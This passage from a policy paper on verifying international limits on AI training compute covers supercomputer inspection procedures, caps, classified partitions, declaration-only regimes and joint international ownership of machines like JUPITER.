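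Continuing inspection gives the fastest warning, but a host can expel inspectors overnight. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving, and to remove or disable its large clusters during that time. This works only if the host follows the withdrawal rules. They also mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing a licence. A one-week licence, if not renewed, would stop JUPITER before it reached 10²⁵ FLOP. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that such proposals depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist "at governance grade".

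Exclusion has one advantage for a host with secrets. As Baker and colleagues point out, a cap on the computing power a state owns requires no checks on how it uses the chips. Other states need only a declaration and confidence that there are no large hidden clusters. But a cap of 800 processors would remove about 97% of the chips in one of the largest AI Factories. It would also be hard to police, since Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find data centres reliably only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. The cap would have to cover universities and companies that the state funds or controls, because otherwise a ministry could transfer its machine to one of them.

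One way to choose is to divide the machine's maximum yearly compute by the limit. For JUPITER, the result is about 2.5 at a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 at 10²⁵ and 250 at 10²⁴. Sealed devices with good follow-up might be enough at 10²⁶, but at 10²⁵ the machine needs operator inspection. At 10²⁴, even inspectors would struggle to account for nearly every day of use, so exclusion becomes easier to defend.

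### Operator inspection as a procedure

The six steps below combine published proposals with what the earlier cases suggest about administrators and host states.

1. The host declares the hardware and every route to access time. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to register the type, number, serial numbers and connections of their chips, with updates at least every 90 days. A public supercomputer's declaration should also list each way to use the machine without an open call, including the host's share, emergency access and maintenance, and name the official who can order it. Inspectors then compare the building with its plans, a method Baker and colleagues borrow from the IAEA to find hidden rooms.

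2. Inspectors reconcile total machine hours with reported jobs. They multiply the number of processors by the hours in the period, then subtract reported jobs, repairs and confirmed idle time. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the servers' power supplies as one way to count the hours. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have the hardware report its use directly to an international agency as well as to the custodian, so the operator would not hold the only copy.

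3. Inspectors review administrator activity. They look for new accounts, reserved nodes, programs started outside the queue and gaps in the logs. The operator's systems should copy each entry immediately to a computer that the administrators cannot alter. Scher and colleagues do not include administrator accounts in their list of verification methods, but a ministry would probably need those accounts to bypass vetting.

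4. Inspectors interview staff. According to Baker and colleagues, the people who would know about an undeclared run include the engineers who carry it out, the officials who order it and the staff who manage the cluster. They suggest that employees regularly visit a building secured by the inspectors. Every visit would last equally long, so that the host could not tell who had reported something. The host would have to change any law that forbids such conversations.

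5. Inspectors examine a sample of jobs under managed access. Suppose a host splits a run of 10²⁵ FLOP into 100 jobs with false labels. If inspectors pick 3% of all jobs at random and recognise training when they see it, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. With ten larger jobs the chance falls to 26%. Inspectors should therefore examine every very large job and sample the rest.

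6. Inspectors return after an upgrade or a change of purpose. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and prior approval for any transfer of chips. The terms for a supercomputer also need a clause on purpose. If the host moves the machine to a classified network, as happened with Venado, it should leave the tier on the same day.

When a finding is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues would start with a request for clarification, then investigate the suspicious jobs or staff more closely, then let people inspect code directly. In extreme cases, the host would have to switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, which is fast enough to matter for a two-week run.

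The same draft handles a suspected violation by a leading power less well. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so the United States could block an inspection at Oak Ridge and China could block one at its own centres. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) propose in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, because states rarely make a formal accusation when a great power protects the violator. An automatic trigger seems close to essential for a machine that a great power owns, and it could be unexplained hours above an agreed number.

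The parties also have to decide who inspects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that states inspected each other directly in 95% of bilateral cases. In multilateral treaties, an international body supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases. They also warn about pay, since IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 or more. Much of the procedure above needs experienced supercomputer administrators, who are probably easier to hire than those engineers, but many of them work for the centres they would have to inspect.

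### A machine with a classified partition

A hypothetical supercomputer has 10,000 processors. A joint owner allots half of the computing time to outside applicants, and the host gets the other half. The host has put 2,000 of the processors in a classified partition, which counts against its share and is closed to inspectors. The table shows what inspectors might find for a 30-day month.

| Processor-hours | Open part | Classified partition |
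|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 5,760,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Outside applicants' jobs | 3,300,000 | None |
| Host's own jobs | 2,000,000 | Not disclosed |
| Repairs and tests | 300,000 | Not disclosed |
| Confirmed idle time | 100,000 | Not disclosed |
| Unexplained | 60,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Training compute this could supply | 9 × 10²² FLOP | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

In the open part, inspectors have explained almost everything. The partition leaves 24 times as many hours unexplained, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks or one of 10²⁵ in about five months. Several questions stay unanswered:

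- Does the partition really contain only 2,000 processors?
- What did they compute?
- Did anyone bring in a model from the open part, or from elsewhere, and train it further?
- Can the partition's administrators also alter logs in the open part?

Further training of an existing model may be the most serious risk. Scher and colleagues would ban such runs above 10²³ FLOP for models that predate the agreement, and the partition could reach that limit in a day and a half.

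A sealed power meter might show that some training was happening in the partition, but it would not reliably show how much. Inspectors could also ask cleared staff one narrow question, such as whether any job had trained a language model.

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows sensitive facilities to have more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners, but it also requires operators to switch off chips whenever the available checks cannot provide enough assurance. With today's technology, operators would probably have to switch off a closed partition of this size, which no defence ministry would accept.

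The size of the partition matters more than its secrecy. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the 2,000 processors in the partition would need about four years to reach it, and other states could reasonably leave it closed. At a limit of 10²⁵, they could accept a closed partition of about 800 processors, or 400 if they allow for faster training at 8-bit precision. If the host wants to keep more than that closed, it should physically remove the 2,000 processors and declare them as a separate facility outside the tier. The agreement's general rules would then apply to them, and the remaining 8,000 could keep running under inspection.

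### Objections to operator inspection

The most obvious difficulty is protecting defence and commercial secrets. According to an article in Lawfare, states fear that others will exploit weaknesses in their military or industrial systems, and companies fear losing the ideas that give them an advantage. The article argues that modern cryptography can run an agreed check on private data and reveal only the result. Baker and colleagues add a simpler precaution from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors read their instruments on site while the owner watches. These measures work well for ordinary research and some commercial work, but less well for weapons simulations, where even the size and timing of jobs may be secret. A host can run such simulations on another machine, since it need not put every computer in the permitted-use tier.

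Governments also object that inspection infringes their sovereignty. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The two countries also disagreed on other points. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, an omission Scher and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of detecting them. A host that refuses inspectors could likewise leave its machine out of the tier, but it should not then expect the machine to keep running as though others had checked it.

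Governments have accepted close inspection when it was mutual. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years under a 1987 missile treaty, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspectors watched vehicles leave but could not enter the factory. Operator inspection requires more access, because files can leave a supercomputing centre without passing through a gate.

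Open research centres publish their awards and are easy to find, so they can fairly complain that they may attract inspectors while companies and military sites run larger machines with less scrutiny. Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem by covering every large cluster, whoever owns it, although they acknowledge that lighter checks at sensitive sites could look unfair. The parties could also pay for inspections from a common budget and let centres replace some visits with open data. A climate group that publishes its code has little need for managed access.

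The most serious objection is that a state can train on undeclared or private machines. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belonged to small and unknown owners.

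A small fraction of those chips would be enough. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, and they are unsure whether states could find a data centre of that size. They also cite a trend in which the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year, so smaller sites will matter more over time. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is right that large-scale AI development is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, but this helps less with small sites.

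Even strict inspection of JUPITER would achieve little without chip tracking and rules for private data centres, because a state could do a prohibited run on another machine. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the paper on the sealed-device system, treats data centres unknown to the verifier as "out of scope". Koopmanschap and Barten see chip tracking as the main remedy. If states track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones mainly when the agreement begins. Private machines need the same limits and checks as public ones, because otherwise a ministry could hire a company to do the run.

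### The case for a tier without inspection

An agreement may still be worth having even if no host will admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues describe early stages in which the United States and China would confidentially report the locations and sizes of their data centres to each other every year, and give notice of very large training runs. Checks on how the chips are used would come later. A permitted-use tier could begin the same way, with each host declaring its machines and how it divides their time.

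Such declarations could give early warning. If a host had reported for three years that outside researchers used half of a machine, and then closed it for two months, other governments would have a specific change to ask about. A late report or a sudden change of purpose would also be informative. None of these would prove a violation, but they could prompt intelligence agencies to look more closely.

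Through the declarations, operators would also learn to count hours in the same way, and officials in different capitals would learn whom to call. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an initial, incomplete verification system whose legal powers and precedents would let states close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. This is a strong argument for starting early, since states cannot train inspectors or agree on log formats in the middle of a crisis.

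A declaration would also make a breach riskier for the host. To hide a run, the host would have to sign a false declaration, which its own staff could later expose. Without a declaration, the host could say it had never promised anything about that machine.

If a tier has no inspections, other states may come to treat a declared machine as a verified one. The Biological Weapons Convention also began without inspectors and still has none. Such a tier should therefore give states the right to introduce inspections on a fixed date, or after a defined event such as a missed report. Until then, other governments should assume that the host state can use each machine's full capacity.

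### Joint international ownership

Several governments could also own and run a machine together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which countries would share the cost of building and operating a large computing cluster. They could use it to train frontier models, study AI safety or provide computing time for research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a version that would bring leading experts together for safety research.

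The main attraction for an agreement on AI training is that no single government would have to give the operator orders. Joint ownership alone does not achieve this, as the host's share of EuroHPC machines shows. Users of those machines also have little control. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats EuroHPC as large-scale public provision that is still far from self-government by its users.

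Joint operation would divide control more effectively. Administrators from at least two rival states could be required to approve every new account, large reservation and change to the logs. The host government would have no reserved time on the machine and would apply for it like everyone else. A ministry could then order a secret run only with the help of a rival state's staff.

Rivals may not want a joint project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western companies, but considers a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". An allied project would be easier to agree on, but it would not reassure China. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* raises a doubt about developing frontier models jointly, because a project powerful enough to affect international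 stability could also spread dangerous systems. A shared machine for climate science or safety research would avoid some of this risk, because its members would not have to share their best models.

The machine would still be on some country's territory, and that country's government could expel the foreign staff and take it over. Scher and colleagues mention placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a party left the agreement. A supercomputer in a smaller neutral state would be harder for either rival to seize, but the neutral state would need its own inspectors.
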